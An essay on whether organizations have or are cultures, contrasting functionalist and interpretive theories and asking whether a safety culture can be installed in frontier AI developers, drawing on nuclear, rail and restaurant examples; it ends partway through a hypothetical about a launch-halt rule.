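# Do organizations have cultures or are they cultures? The functionalist and interpretive views, and whether safety culture can be installed in an AI developer

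## What organizational culture and safety culture mean, and how the dispute began

Organizational culture is the set of practices and meanings that an organization's members share and pass on to newcomers. Scholars of organizations took the idea from anthropology and sociology at the end of the 1970s and have disagreed about it almost from the start. On the functionalist view, culture is something an organization has, a variable like structure or pay that managers can steer. On the interpretive view, culture is something an organization is, shared meaning that all its members continually produce. Since the nuclear accident at Chernobyl in 1986, investigators and regulators have asked dangerous industries to have a "safety culture", and the companies that build the most capable AI systems now face the same request. Whether an organization can comply depends partly on which view of culture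 is right.

### The basic terms

A restaurant's culture is the set of unwritten rules that its staff learn on the job and teach to newcomers. A new waiter learns the menu from a printed sheet, but nobody gives him written instructions never to argue with the head chef during service, or to save complaints for the staff meal. He picks up these rules within two weeks, and a year later he teaches them to someone else.

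Practices are what the members of a group regularly do and expect of one another, whether or not anyone has written it down. For example, a cook carrying a hot pan behind a colleague calls out "behind", and colleagues will correct one who forgets. In *Safety Culture*, a guide from a French institute for industrial safety, Besnard, Boissières and colleagues (2018) describe practices as shared, repeated ways of doing things and connect them to ways of thinking (knowledge, beliefs and common values). An outsider can read the organization chart and watch people at work, but Besnard and colleagues consider unstated assumptions the hardest part of a culture to perceive and to change.

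Espoused values are what an organization says it values, as distinct from what its members do. Suppose a restaurant owner hangs a notice in the corridor that puts the welfare of staff first, then praises a cook for working through Saturday night with a burned hand. He may well believe the notice. Edgar Schein, an organizational psychologist whose work is cited throughout this literature, argues in a passage quoted by nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture* that investigators reach the deeper levels of a culture by looking for inconsistencies between conduct and stated values, then finding out what drives the conduct.

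A subculture is the distinct set of practices and meanings of a group within an organization. In a restaurant, for example, the cooks may take a returned plate as an insult, while the waiters, who live on tips, take it as a chance to please a customer. Besnard and colleagues point out that every human group develops a culture. An employee therefore belongs to several at once, such as those of a team, an occupation, a site and a country, and speaking of "the culture" of a company is a simplification.

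Safety culture, in the broad sense, means the aspects of an organization's culture that affect how it handles danger. In the restaurant, it shows in whether a dishwasher who sees oil on the floor can hold up service until someone mops it, and in how the others treat him afterwards. Every organization has a safety culture in this sense, good or bad. Many authors use the term more narrowly, for cultures that put safety first, and by their definition an organization can lack one.

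People constantly mix up the two usages. Glendon and Stanton, in *Perspectives on safety culture*, repeat three meanings that a British professional body for safety specialists reviewed in 1994. The first is the neutral sense just given. The second covers shared attitudes and practices concerning safety and the need for effective controls, and the third covers whatever determines an organization's commitment to its safety programme and its skill in running it. *What is safety culture?*, from the British rail safety body RSSB, says there is no universal definition and lists several competing ones, including "the way we do things around here" and a "constructed system of meaning" through which people understand hazards. A manager who accepts the first of these might hope to change the culture by changing what people do, but under the second he would have to change what danger means to them,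 which is harder.

### How culture entered the study of organizations

Histories of the subject usually begin with *On Studying Organizational Cultures*, a short paper by the British organization scholar Andrew Pettigrew (1979). He had been studying a private boarding school founded in 1934 by a man of strong and idiosyncratic personality. He organized its history around what the anthropologist Victor Turner called social dramas, the critical events that stand out from routine. At the school, these were the founding headmaster's retirement in 1953, his successors' departures in 1958 and 1968, and a structural change in 1972 that altered the school's population. Pettigrew interviewed staff and pupils and gave them questionnaires in 1973 and 1974. For the earlier decades, he relied on long interviews with former masters, governors and pupils, and on private papers and speeches.

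Research on founders at the time dealt mostly with their psychology, such as their need for achievement or power. Pettigrew wanted to know what founders create, and how one person's drive becomes purpose and commitment that others share. He argued that founders create symbols, vocabularies, rituals and myths as well as structures and technologies. He defined culture as the system of "publicly and collectively accepted meanings operating for a given group at a given time". He found this definition too blunt for analysis, so he divided the concept into symbol, language, ideology, belief, ritual and myth.

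The school's rituals ranged from the headmaster's breakfast to dramatic public meetings that exposed those who had broken with its ways. It had its own vocabulary and dress. It stood in an isolated place and had clear rules for handling strangers. Its members told stories about how people around it had persecuted the school and about the founder's extraordinary empathy.

Both later camps could claim this paper as a precursor. In it, a founder deliberately shapes a culture. Yet Pettigrew also held that a vision becomes an ideology only once the organization endorses it, that a founder has to earn commitment, and that the culture, once it exists, constrains every later attempt to deal with purpose and commitment. Studying a new organization lets a researcher watch a culture form, but it also favours the founder, who can often choose staff in person and has no older customs to overcome. Pettigrew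 called the paper speculative and made little direct use of his data in it. The paper is good evidence that a founder can play a large part in starting a culture, but much weaker evidence that a new chief executive can replace the culture of a forty-year-old organization.

Two books published in 1982 gave managers a simpler message. *In Search of Excellence*, by Thomas Peters and Robert Waterman, former colleagues at the consulting firm McKinsey, traced the success of admired American companies in large part to values that their staff shared. *Corporate Cultures*, by Terrence Deal and Allan Kennedy, argued that companies with strong cultures, meaning clear beliefs, celebrated heroes and regular rituals, outperform the rest. American firms were then losing ground to Japanese competitors, and the books offered an explanation that executives could act on. Both books promised that a strong culture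 would make a company more successful, and readers naturally inferred that management could build one. The inference from successful companies looks unreliable, because an author who only lists what they have in common has not checked whether unsuccessful companies share it.

Scholars who had taken the concept from anthropology had a different complaint, since ethnographers do not normally describe a village's culture as something its headman could replace with a better one. By 1983 Linda Smircich had named the split, distinguishing culture as something an organization has from culture as something it is. According to Glendon and Stanton, functionalist writers assume that managers can and should shape culture to serve corporate interests, while interpretive writers hold that all the members create the culture and no group owns it. On the interpretive view, managers who try to drive culture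 from the top are working from an inadequate model and will probably fail.

### Chernobyl and "safety culture"

Nuclear engineers adopted the word "culture" separately, after the Chernobyl accident. On 26 April 1986 the operators of Chernobyl's fourth reactor were running an electrical test during a scheduled shutdown. They had withdrawn most of the control rods and switched off important safety systems when the power surged and destroyed the reactor. That summer an advisory group to the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, reviewed the Soviet account of the accident. The IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986) presented the group's findings and introduced the term "safety culture". The group concluded that formal procedures needed to go together with "the creation and maintenance of a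 'nuclear safety culture'", which it described as a process of reinforcement to use alongside disciplinary measures. Within a few years the term had spread beyond the nuclear industry. As examples, Glendon and Stanton cite the official inquiries into the fire at King's Cross underground station in London and the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea, which reported in 1988 and 1990. Besnard and colleagues explain the term's appeal by reference to Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in the same year. Investigators could not explain either disaster by the conduct of front-line staff alone, and in these and later accidents they found ways of working, widely shared in the organization, that were incompatible with safe operation.

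The 1986 report left the meaning of "safety culture" open, as the same group acknowledged when it defined the term in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991). The definition is the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that makes it an overriding priority that "nuclear plant safety issues receive the attention warranted by their significance". This is the narrow, approving sense of the term, in which a plant can lack a safety culture. The group divided safety culture into a framework, for which management is responsible, and the attitudes of staff at all levels in responding to that framework. It acknowledged that people who carry out good practices mechanically do not satisfy the definition, and that attitudes are intangible, so an assessor has to work from outward signs. It also expected nearly everyone in the industry to read the description and reply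 that they already did all this.

A year later the group revised its account of the accident. New Soviet reports had persuaded it that faults in the reactor's design mattered much more than it had thought, and that some of the operators' supposed violations had broken no rule. Staff at another plant, Ignalina, had discovered the flaw in the control rods in 1983, and nobody had corrected it. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) still diagnoses a deficient safety culture, and extends that diagnosis from the plant to the people who designed, built and regulated Soviet reactors. That may well be right, since leaving a known flaw in place is a clear example of poor safety culture. But a diagnosis is loose if it can still apply after the facts have changed so much. Decades of further use have not made the concept much more precise. In *Organisational Culture*, Borys (2014) drew on a literature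 review, interviews and focus groups, and found it still ambiguous and of limited use to people who manage workplace safety.

### Installing, influencing and requiring

The dispute is about both what culture is and whether anyone can install it, and answering one question does not settle the other. Even if the functionalists are right that culture is a variable with effects of its own, it may be as far beyond anyone's control as the weather. And if culture is shared meaning that all the members produce, the chief executive still has more influence over it than most members do.

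Official statements tend to pass over this dispute. The IAEA's advisers wrote in 1986 of creating a safety culture, and in 1992 they wrote that it "must be instilled" through the attitudes and practices of management. More recently, the agency has offered organizations a model to help them set goals, make changes and measure progress, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture*. In the same article, Caroline Pike, who advises on safety culture at the IAEA, says that culture often affects behaviour unconsciously. Her remark is compatible with the model only if making changes to a culture means something weaker than making changes to a piece of equipment.

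Installing a culture is different from influencing or requiring one. To install a culture is to decide what it should be and bring it about predictably. To influence a culture is to change the conditions in which it forms, such as hiring, pay or the treatment of people who bring bad news, without controlling the result. To require a culture is to oblige an organization to have or promote one, usually from outside and with some penalty for failure.

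The restaurant owner would like his cooks to report their burns. He could install a reporting culture if he could announce it on Monday and count on having it by Friday. He can certainly stop praising cooks who hide injuries and pay for the hours a burned cook misses. The cooks may then start reporting, or they may decide that he is collecting evidence against them. A health inspector can also require him by letter to have a reporting culture. Her demand is reasonable if he has some influence over what happens in his kitchen, even if he can't install a culture, so the demand is not evidence that he can.

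The interpretive objection is therefore strongest against the idea that managers can install a culture. Someone can believe that no manager has ever installed a culture and still think that managers influence cultures every day, often without meaning to.

### Why the question matters for AI developers

Several groups now apply the nuclear industry's language of safety culture to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary means of complying with part of the European Union's AI Act, includes a measure to promote "a healthy risk culture". The chapter containing this measure applies only to providers of the most advanced models, a group the European Commission describes as small.

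Former employees also use the word. David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's framework for judging whether its models are dangerous, resigned in the autumn of 2026 and explained why in *The Atlantic*. He argued that specific rules and new laws would not go deep enough, and People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* quotes him as saying, "We need to talk about culture". He wanted AI companies to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices. That may be true, but it describes what the company does, and Robinson's complaint was about how people there think. He had considered staying to fight for a change in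 that thinking, but according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, he judged it next to impossible at the speed the company was moving. One departing employee's word is not much evidence, but it does bear on how far someone below the top can influence such a company.

In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) credits Anthropic, a rival developer whose founders built it around the fear of what AI might do, with working hard to cultivate a safety culture. He sees the results among its technical staff but says much of the company does not share that culture. In the *Fortune* report *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) names some of the groups involved: effective altruists, who belong to a movement for doing the most good that evidence and reasoning allow, and people whose hopes rested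 on the company's stock market listing. Neither writer set out to do an ethnography, but if they are even roughly right, Anthropic has subcultures, as the restaurant has its kitchen and dining room. A demand that it promote a healthy risk culture doesn't specify which subculture has to change.

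## The functionalist view: culture as something an organization has

Smircich's 1983 review, which separated the two views, identified five themes in research connecting culture with organizations: comparative management, corporate culture, organizational cognition, organizational symbolism, and unconscious processes and organization. Researchers in comparative management ask how a country's culture affects the firms there. Those who study corporate culture ask how the values and rituals a firm develops affect its success. Both groups take the functionalist view, treating culture as a variable that differs from firm to firm and helps explain other differences between them. Researchers working on the other three themes treat the organization itself as a culture, whether they see it as a body of shared knowledge, a pattern of symbols or an expression of the unconscious mind.

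### Culture as a variable

In comparative management, employees bring culture into the firm from the surrounding society, from family, church and community, as Abad-Merchán and López-Parra (2015) explain in *La cultura organizacional versus la organización como cultura*. Their main example is a study of IBM by the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede. He compared subsidiaries in different countries and described national differences on four dimensions: individualism, acceptance of unequal power, avoidance of uncertainty, and "masculinity", which concerns the separate roles a society gives men and women. Managers of an international company can't change a national culture, but they could use the results to fit the company's policies to each country.

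The reinsurer Swiss Re applied the same idea to industrial safety. It compared attitudes to safety in oil, gas and petrochemical plants and concluded that the country where a plant operated mattered more than its corporate headquarters, so that a European-owned refinery in the United States resembled an American refinery more than a European one. In *The Use and Abuse of "Culture"* (2018), the sociologist Andrew Hopkins objects that the study's regions group dissimilar countries together, with one region combining Europe, Singapore and Egypt. He prefers a 2009 study by Mearns and Yule, who found that workers' view of management's commitment to safety affected conduct and accident rates more than national values did. If they are right, managers can do a good deal to influence safety whatever the national culture.

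Research on corporate culture treats culture as something the organization produces. In *Understanding Organizational Culture*, Alvesson (2002) represents this view by drawing culture as one box among several, next to strategy, structure, technology and the business concept. These elements affect one another, so a firm's culture may fit its strategy badly, and a manager might correct the misfit by changing either one. Advocates expect the right culture to give staff a sense of identity, make them committed to the organization, keep it stable and guide them towards appropriate conduct. These researchers ask, in a phrase of Smircich's that Alvesson quotes, "how to mold and shape internal culture" to suit managers' purposes.

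The label "functionalist" comes from social theory. In 1979 Gibson Burrell and Gareth Morgan classified social theories by whether they treat the social world as existing much as the physical world does or as depending on how people understand it. They also classified them by whether they try to explain what holds society together or how people might escape its constraints. In their scheme, functionalists treat the social world as a set of fairly solid facts that a researcher can identify and measure. They want to explain what keeps society in order and to produce knowledge that people can use. A manager who commissions a staff survey, finds low scores for openness and orders a training course is taking this approach.

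### The argument for installing a culture

Put as steps, the case for installing a culture runs like this:

1. One can tell an organization's culture apart from its structure and strategy.
2. One can identify what state the culture is in.
3. Culture affects what people do.
4. Leaders hold levers that change culture predictably.
5. So leaders can install the culture they want.

Whether leaders can install a culture depends mostly on the levers. Culture's effect on conduct gives leaders a reason to install one, but does not show that they can. The first two steps matter because a leader who cannot say what she is changing, or find out whether it has changed, may still change something, but nobody could credit her with installing a culture.

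### Separating culture from everything else

The usual definitions make it hard to tell culture apart from the rest of an organization. Alvesson (1989), in *Concepts of Organizational Culture and Presumed Links to Efficiency*, collected definitions from the management literature and found that together they covered behaviour, norms, knowledge, beliefs, assumptions, values, symbols and emotions, which leaves out little of what goes on in an office. In his best example, Meryl Louis, a scholar of workplace culture, had counted team-based work in coal mines among the effects of the miners' culture. But she had also defined culture to include socially transmitted patterns of behaviour. Working in teams is one of those patterns, so by her definition it was part of the miners' culture and could hardly be an effect of it.

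Alvesson also objects to writers who contrast culture with bureaucracy, as if a firm could choose to run on either shared values or rules. Following rules is itself a habit of mind that people have to learn, so an office where everyone does it has as much culture as one where nobody does.

The functionalist can reply with an example from Alvesson's own later book. Suppose three companies have the same rule that factory managers may approve investments only up to £25,000. In the first, exceeding the limit means dismissal. In the second, people treat the figure as a rough guide. In the third, they expect young managers to obey it, while successful older ones ignore it. The formal rule is the same but the culture differs, so structure and culture are distinct. I think this reply succeeds, but it creates a problem for the functionalist, because a manager who writes a new rule doesn't know quite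 what he has introduced until his staff have decided how to take it.

### Finding out what state a culture is in

Suppose the restaurant owner gives his cooks a questionnaire about openness. He has already decided that openness is what matters in his kitchen, and he won't learn about habits he didn't think to ask about. The National Academies' *Enhancing Organizational Performance* (1997) objects to questionnaires in general on these grounds, because researchers have to decide in advance what a culture is like in order to measure it. Edgar Schein's method has a milder version of this problem. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Coming to a New Awareness of Organizational Culture*, he looks for a group's underlying assumptions using categories adapted from an earlier comparison of whole societies, such as whether people aim to master nature or live in harmony with it.

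Hopkins's simpler test is to watch what happens when somebody breaks the supposed rule. In some companies, a person who walks downstairs without holding the handrail gets a reminder, or at least a raised eyebrow. On Hopkins's own campus, all the cyclists ignore the signs to dismount, and nothing happens to them. By this test, holding the handrail is part of the culture in those companies, but dismounting is not part of the culture on the campus. The test works well for a single visible practice but is much harder to apply to a whole safety culture, because many of the relevant situations are rare.

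### Whether culture affects conduct

The management writers of the 1980s claimed that culture not only affects conduct but can make a firm successful. Ralph Kilmann, one of Alvesson's main targets in the 1989 paper, described culture as the "social energy" that moves a corporation. Alvesson reduces the common model to multiplying the direction of a firm's values and norms by their strength to get the efforts and priorities of its employees. On this model, a strong culture with the right direction should produce a successful firm.

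Alvesson doubts that a culture's strength is a quantity, since a distinctive culture might favour reflection as easily as action. He also doubts that many norms of conduct extend across a whole company. A firm whose chief executive, typist and product designer all followed the same norms would be grotesque, because firms depend on people doing different things. Even when a group does share a norm, the cause is often something other than culture. Schein had observed that work groups typically hold output down to what they consider a fair day's work, but may raise it when the company is in trouble. Alvesson answers that the workers' economic situation then explains the norm, and culture adds little to the explanation.

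Some cultural explanations are also circular. Johannes Pennings and Christopher Gresov, whom Alvesson quotes, point out that researchers often infer norms from regular behaviour and values from norms, then use the values to explain the behaviour. For example, a researcher might say that the restaurant's cooks hide their burns because they have a culture of hiding burns, and then cite the hiding as evidence of the culture.

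Even when a cultural explanation isn't circular, it may be wrong. Schein describes a packaged-foods company that bought a chain of hamburger restaurants. Many of the chain's managers disliked the new parent's philosophy and left, the parent replaced them with its own people, and it eventually sold the chain after losing a lot of money. Schein attributes the failure to culture, but Alvesson attributes it to the replacements not understanding the fast-food business. The managers' reason for leaving sounds cultural, so Schein has a point about how the trouble began, but their replacements' ignorance of the business seems enough to explain much of the loss.

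Hopkins, who thinks managers can change cultures, accepts much of this criticism. Investigators attributed a "culture of casual compliance" to BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 people in 2005. Hopkins finds the phrase useful as a description because it groups many small departures from procedure. But he finds it harmful as a root cause because it stops the inquiry before anyone asks about incentives, supervision or badly written procedures, and it encourages people to blame the workers.

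Even so, an organization's culture can affect how its members behave. When a new cook stops mentioning his burns because the others laughed at him, their established practice has changed his conduct, and that explanation isn't circular. Alvesson himself allows that managers' use of symbols may affect attitudes and reduce conflict, as the organization theorist Jeffrey Pfeffer had argued. But Pfeffer thought outside constraints largely determined sales and profits. A culture can change how people behave without making the company more successful, so a company that wants fewer accidents needs evidence about the culture's effect on accidents.

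### The levers

Schein gives the best-known account of how leaders change a culture. In a passage that Hopkins quotes, he says they do it through "what they systematically pay attention to", which includes what they notice, comment on, measure, control and reward. The word "systematically" matters. If a restaurant owner asks about the takings every night and about injuries once a year, his cooks will conclude that he cares more about the takings, even if he gives a speech on safety.

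*Embedding Mechanisms*, a summary of Schein's 2010 account, lists six primary levers:

- what leaders regularly attend to, measure and control
- how they react to crises
- how they allocate resources
- what they model, teach and coach
- how they allocate rewards and status
- whom they recruit, promote and expel

Schein treats organizational design as secondary, and expects it to support the culture only if it is consistent with the six primary mechanisms. Hopkins gives structure a larger role but sees no conflict with Schein's view, because leaders who care about something build structures to achieve it.

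His clearest case is the railway around Sydney. Managers wanted punctual trains, which often meant arriving and leaving within three minutes of the timetable. Senior managers received punctuality figures twice a day, after each peak hour. Supervisors monitored drivers in detail and penalized them for lateness, and many employees' only job was to keep the trains on time. Punctuality became a habit at every level. After a fatal accident in 1999, an inquiry found that this habit had encouraged drivers to speed, which had contributed to the crash.

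After its well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, BP tried to improve safety by changing its structure. It put a safety and operational risk manager on the management committee of each business unit. These managers reported to more senior safety managers, in a line that ended with the chief executive, rather than to the head of the unit, so they could oppose the unit head without endangering their careers. One of them told Hopkins, unprompted, that "structure builds culture". He was hardly a neutral witness, since the reform had given managers like him their power, but the mechanism is plausible.

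Hopkins also describes a Korean shipyard that was building vessels for Shell. Fatality rates in Korean yards were high, which one could have blamed on the national culture. Shell supervised the contract closely and insisted that the yard dismiss managers when workers died. Hopkins reports that safety improved dramatically, and he takes the case as evidence against consultants' claim that changing a culture takes five to seven years. The improvement is more believable because deaths are harder to hide than minor injuries. It is less clear that the culture changed, since the yard's managers may have changed their behavior only while Shell was watching.

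The psychologist James Reason took the engineering idea furthest. In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), he argued that an organization could engineer a safety culture by building its parts. People have to report errors and near misses. They will do so only if they trust management to separate honest mistakes from recklessness, so the organization needs a fair way of assigning blame. It also has to let expertise override rank in an emergency, and to act on what it learns from the reports. Each part gives managers something definite to build, such as a confidential reporting system. Yet Reason also compared a safety culture to a state of grace, "striven for but rarely attained", which seems at odds with the claim that it can be engineered. He seems to have thought that managers could build the parts without being sure that a safety culture would result.

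These cases show that leaders can influence culture, but they are weaker evidence that leaders can do so predictably. The railway became punctual, but it also got speeding, which no one had ordered. Hopkins imagines a building site where the rules require both hard hats and harnesses, but workers wear only the hats. Management used what looks like the same method for both practices, and it worked for only one. Schein adds a condition in *How Leaders Embed and Transmit Culture*: a leader's assumptions become shared as the organization succeeds at its main task. Leaders don't fully control that success. They also don't choose their priorities freely, and Hopkins traces those priorities in large part to public anger, regulators and the threat of prosecution.

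A functionalist can answer that no management tool has perfectly predictable effects. Pay rises sometimes fail to keep staff, but nobody concludes that companies can't set pay. This is a fair answer, but it is stronger support for the claim that managers can influence a culture than for the claim that they can install one.

### Changing practices first

Hofstede and Hopkins offer a version of the functionalist view that avoids many of these objections. Hofstede, who had studied the values of whole nations, thought it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to change adults' collective values in an intended direction. But he thought managers could influence practices "in more or less predictable ways" by changing the organizational structures and systems that practices depend on. Reason quoted the passage in 1997, and Hopkins builds on it.

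Many companies start with employees' values. Hopkins describes one whose safety adviser wanted employees to hold safety as a core personal value, and extended the programme to 24 hours a day, including at home. But an employee may work carefully all week and spend Sunday with a motorcycle club that admires risk. To change his conduct there, the company would have to change the club, and it is very unlikely to succeed. At work, it can decide what equipment he uses, how his supervisor spends time and what happens when he skips a step.

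According to Hopkins, values then tend to follow. People feel tension when they act against their values, and if they can't change the action, they tend to change the values. He gives the example of seat belts, which few drivers wore at first. After governments made them compulsory and fined those who refused, drivers complied, and in time most came to believe that wearing a belt was a good idea.

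The argument is attractive because it makes a manager's task much easier. She doesn't need to know what people think or win them over, and she can see whether they have adopted a new practice. Even Alvesson, in his 1989 critique, agrees that clever managers can probably change the surface of a culture, such as norms about achievement at work. If culture is mainly practice, as Hopkins defines it, then a manager who reliably changes practices has come close to installing a culture.

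Seat belts are weaker evidence for the change in values. Drivers also heard years of publicity about crashes, and a generation grew up that had never driven without a belt, so compulsion may not be the only cause. The psychology also gives less support than it seems to. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith paid students to tell someone that a dull task had been enjoyable. Students who received one dollar later rated the task more highly than those who received twenty, presumably because twenty dollars was reason enough to say it. By the same logic, a worker who wears a harness only to keep his job has little need to start believing in harnesses. A manager may therefore have to apply enough pressure to change the practice, but not so much that workers can explain their compliance by the pressure alone.

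Wearing a seat belt is also an unusually easy practice to specify. The restaurant owner can require his cooks to report every burn and can check the reports against their hands, but he can't list in advance everything else he would like to hear about, such as a pan handle that feels slightly loose. Hopkins would expect a cook who has reported burns for a year to mention the handle too. He may be right, but the seat belt example isn't evidence for this, because it shows only that drivers came to believe in a practice they already followed.

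## The interpretive view: culture as something an organization is

Whether the cook mentions the loose pan handle depends on what reporting means in his kitchen. If the cooks think of it as looking out for one another, the handle counts as something to report. If they think of it as paperwork for the owner's insurer, they may record every burn and never think of the handle. Both kitchens have the same practice, so an owner who compares the reports with the burns on his cooks' hands can't tell them apart. Interpretive scholars study what a practice means to the people who follow it, and they ask the same about everything else in an organization, including its budget and organization chart.

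### Culture as a root metaphor

A root metaphor is an image that frames a whole subject. Someone who thinks of a company as a machine looks for worn parts, while someone who sees an organism asks whether it is adapting to its surroundings. Morgan (1980) argued that metaphors had imprisoned organization theory, because scholars took the assumptions behind their work for granted. Images also shape daily life in companies. People commonly picture a company as a pyramid, and Alvesson studied one whose buildings matched that picture by placing top managers physically above everyone else. Its factories had two floors, its divisional headquarters had three, and its corporate headquarters had six and stood on a hill.

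Researchers who use culture as a root metaphor study an organization as if it were a culture, much as an anthropologist studies a village. They treat everything in the organization, including its strategy and structure, as part of that culture. In a phrase that Alvesson quotes from two other scholars, culture "is not just another piece of the puzzle, it is the puzzle". These researchers would even study what the number of employees means to the people who work there. At one science consultancy that wanted to grow but had had little success, employees gave quite different estimates of how many people worked there, and the company built more offices although it had no shortage of space. A researcher using the root metaphor would ask why size mattered so much to these people rather than which estimate was correct.

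If everything in an organization is part of its culture, nobody can say that the culture caused something else there, such as an accident. The metaphor also fits some facts poorly, since a company that can't pay its staff will close whatever they take insolvency to mean. Alvesson concedes this and notes that many researchers who use the metaphor combine it with other kinds of analysis.

Scholars even disagree about whether calling an organization a culture is a metaphor. Harrison Trice and Janice Beyer, whom Alvesson quotes, hold that cultures literally exist wherever people deal with one another for long enough. Morey and Luthans (1985), in *Refining the Displacement of Culture and the Use of Scenes and Themes*, warn that researchers who can treat one thing "as if" it had become another may come to believe that it has. Alvesson seems right that companies contain rituals and shared meanings,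 as villages do, but that viewing the whole company through them is a choice that hides some things and reveals others. If so, the slogan that an organization is a culture can't settle what managers are able to do, because choosing a viewpoint doesn't make them powerless. To show that managers can't install a culture, interpretive scholars need an argument about how meaning works, and they found the basis for one in anthropology.

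### Webs of meaning

They borrowed mostly from the American anthropologist Clifford Geertz. In *The Interpretation of Cultures*, Geertz (1973) followed the sociologist Max Weber in calling man "an animal suspended in webs of significance he himself has spun", and took culture to be those webs. He concluded that the study of culture is a search for meaning, not laws. This is a problem for a manager who hopes to install a culture, because she would need a law to predict the result.

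Geertz explained the idea with an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Two boys rapidly close their right eyes. One has a twitch and the other is winking at a friend, but a camera would record the same movement for both. The wink carries a message because the boys share a code in which closing one eye on purpose is a secret signal. A third boy may mock the second by winking badly, and his joke fails if the others think he is really winking. Ryle called an account of the movement alone a thin description, and one that includes what the boys mean by it a thick description. Geertz thought thick description is the work of an ethnographer, a researcher who studies a group by spending time among its members.

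Geertz's field notes contain a less tidy example. In the highlands of central Morocco in 1912, robbers attacked the shop of a Jewish trader named Cohen and killed two of his visitors. A traditional trade pact entitled Cohen to several times the value of the stolen goods, but the French, who had recently arrived, had banned such pacts. The local captain gave him verbal permission to collect, but said that if he got killed it was his own problem. Cohen went out with a tribal sheikh and some armed men and seized the herds of the robbers' tribe. The tribe rode up ready to fight, saw who had taken the sheep, and after long talks agreed to pay him five hundred sheep in damages. When Cohen drove them home, the French accused him of spying for rebels, imprisoned him and took the sheep.

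Cohen and both groups of Berbers thought he had collected a debt, while the French thought he had been dealing with the enemy. Geertz heard the story in 1968, so it is poor evidence of exactly what happened, and he warned that an ethnographer's data are always interpretations of other people's interpretations. The story is better evidence for his main point, that people can agree about every movement somebody made and still disagree about what he did.

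Geertz also insisted that culture is public. A wink works only if other people know the code, so one boy can't change what winking means by deciding it means something else. In much the same way, a chief executive can't change how an organization treats bad news by privately deciding that it is welcome.

### Shared knowledge, symbols and unconscious processes

Three of the research themes that Smircich identified use culture as a root metaphor, and they differ over where to look for meaning. Those who study organizational cognition look for shared knowledge. They draw on the anthropologist Ward Goodenough, who defined a society's culture as whatever a person has to know or believe to behave acceptably in it. Geertz rejected this definition because it puts culture inside people's heads, but it gives a researcher a clear task. Morey and Luthans give an example from a city transit company, where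 a visitor would see three people in blue-grey uniforms sitting at a table and writing, without understanding what they were doing. The three would say that they are in the ready-room, filling out trip sheets before pull-out. In outsiders' terms, they are bus drivers doing their paperwork at about five in the morning before they leave the garage. Morey and Luthans recommend learning the insiders' terms before translating them into categories that allow comparison with other organizations.

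Researchers on organizational symbolism look at what objects and actions stand for. In *The Codes of the Dead*, Barley (1983) examined how a funeral director arranges things to manage mourners' impressions. He poses the dead person's face to look asleep, and after removing a body from a bedroom he may make the bed and open the windows. In a companion paper on a funeral home, Barley found that the same codes ran through the director's understanding of his tasks. The composed face and the tidy bed both make death look more like ordinary life. Someone listing the director's duties would probably put the face under embalming and the bed under housekeeping, and miss the connection.

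Researchers who study unconscious processes look for meanings that members could not report if asked. They draw on psychoanalysis and on the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss, who traced myths and customs to unconscious structures of the mind. A well-known example is the psychoanalyst Isabel Menzies's 1960 study of nurses in a London teaching hospital. The hospital divided the work so that each nurse did a few tasks for many patients and seldom got to know any of them. Nurses checked and rechecked even minor decisions. Menzies argued that these habits protected the staff from the anxiety of working close to suffering and death. Her interpretation is plausible but hard to test, because a nurse's denial could mean either that the interpretation is wrong or that the nurse is unaware of her own motives.

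A manager's audit of that hospital would probably have counted the repeated checks as a strength. An auditor asks whether a procedure exists and whether people follow it, while an ethnographer asks what people think they are doing when they follow it. In his MIT Sloan Management Review article, Schein similarly says that researchers can easily record the visible parts of a culture, such as office layout and dress, but often can't explain them. Alvesson gives the example of mergers between Dutch and German companies. The German managers thought a meeting was for making decisions, while the Dutch tended to think it was for exchanging ideas before anyone decided. Minutes and attendance lists would show that both groups had met, but not what each thought the meeting was for.

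Glendon and Stanton expect that researchers will need ethnographic methods to reach an organization's core values, and Van Maanen (2011), in *Ethnography as Work*, calls ethnography perhaps the most telling way to learn how things work there. But ethnography is slow and depends heavily on one observer's judgement. A manager who wants to compare forty sites by the end of the quarter has good reason to send a questionnaire instead, even if she learns less about each site.

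### The argument from interpretation

The interpretive case against installing a culture has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An act by leaders affects what people do only as members interpret it.
2. Members interpret it through meanings they already share.
3. Leaders do not control those meanings.
4. So leaders cannot fix the result in advance.

Van Maanen and Barley (1983), in *Cultural Organization*, describe where shared meanings come from. They regard signs as "essentially devoid of meaning" until a group notices and defines them. Groups do this as they cope with common problems, and the definitions stick when members talk mostly to one another. Strangers in a lift share very little, perhaps how far apart to stand and which way to face. If the lift gets stuck between floors, they may develop a small culture of their own, which ends when somebody frees them. People who join a lasting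 group have to learn its existing definition of the situation to get along, and members already have such definitions when they hear a leader's announcement.

Suppose the chief executive of a company that trains AI models announces that any employee may halt a launch by sending one message, and that the launch will then wait until a senior group has considered the concern. Everyone receives the same clearly worded announcement on the same morning.

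The company's testers remember a colleague who held up an earlier release for a week and was promoted soon afterwards. They see the rule as protection. They expect to be heard, so they raise doubts early and rarely need to halt anything.

The product engineers remember that the company's last safety promise appeared just before a government hearing and that nobody mentioned it again, so they see the rule as a show for outsiders. It doesn't occur to them to use it, and they would think a colleague who did was rather naive for taking a formality literally.

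Some recent recruits have heard about a woman who raised a concern and lost her place on the next project. They see the rule as a trap, because halting a launch puts their names on record, but if they don't halt it and there is an accident, managers can ask why they failed to stop it. Some of these recruits keep quiet, and others halt launches over minor problems to protect themselves.

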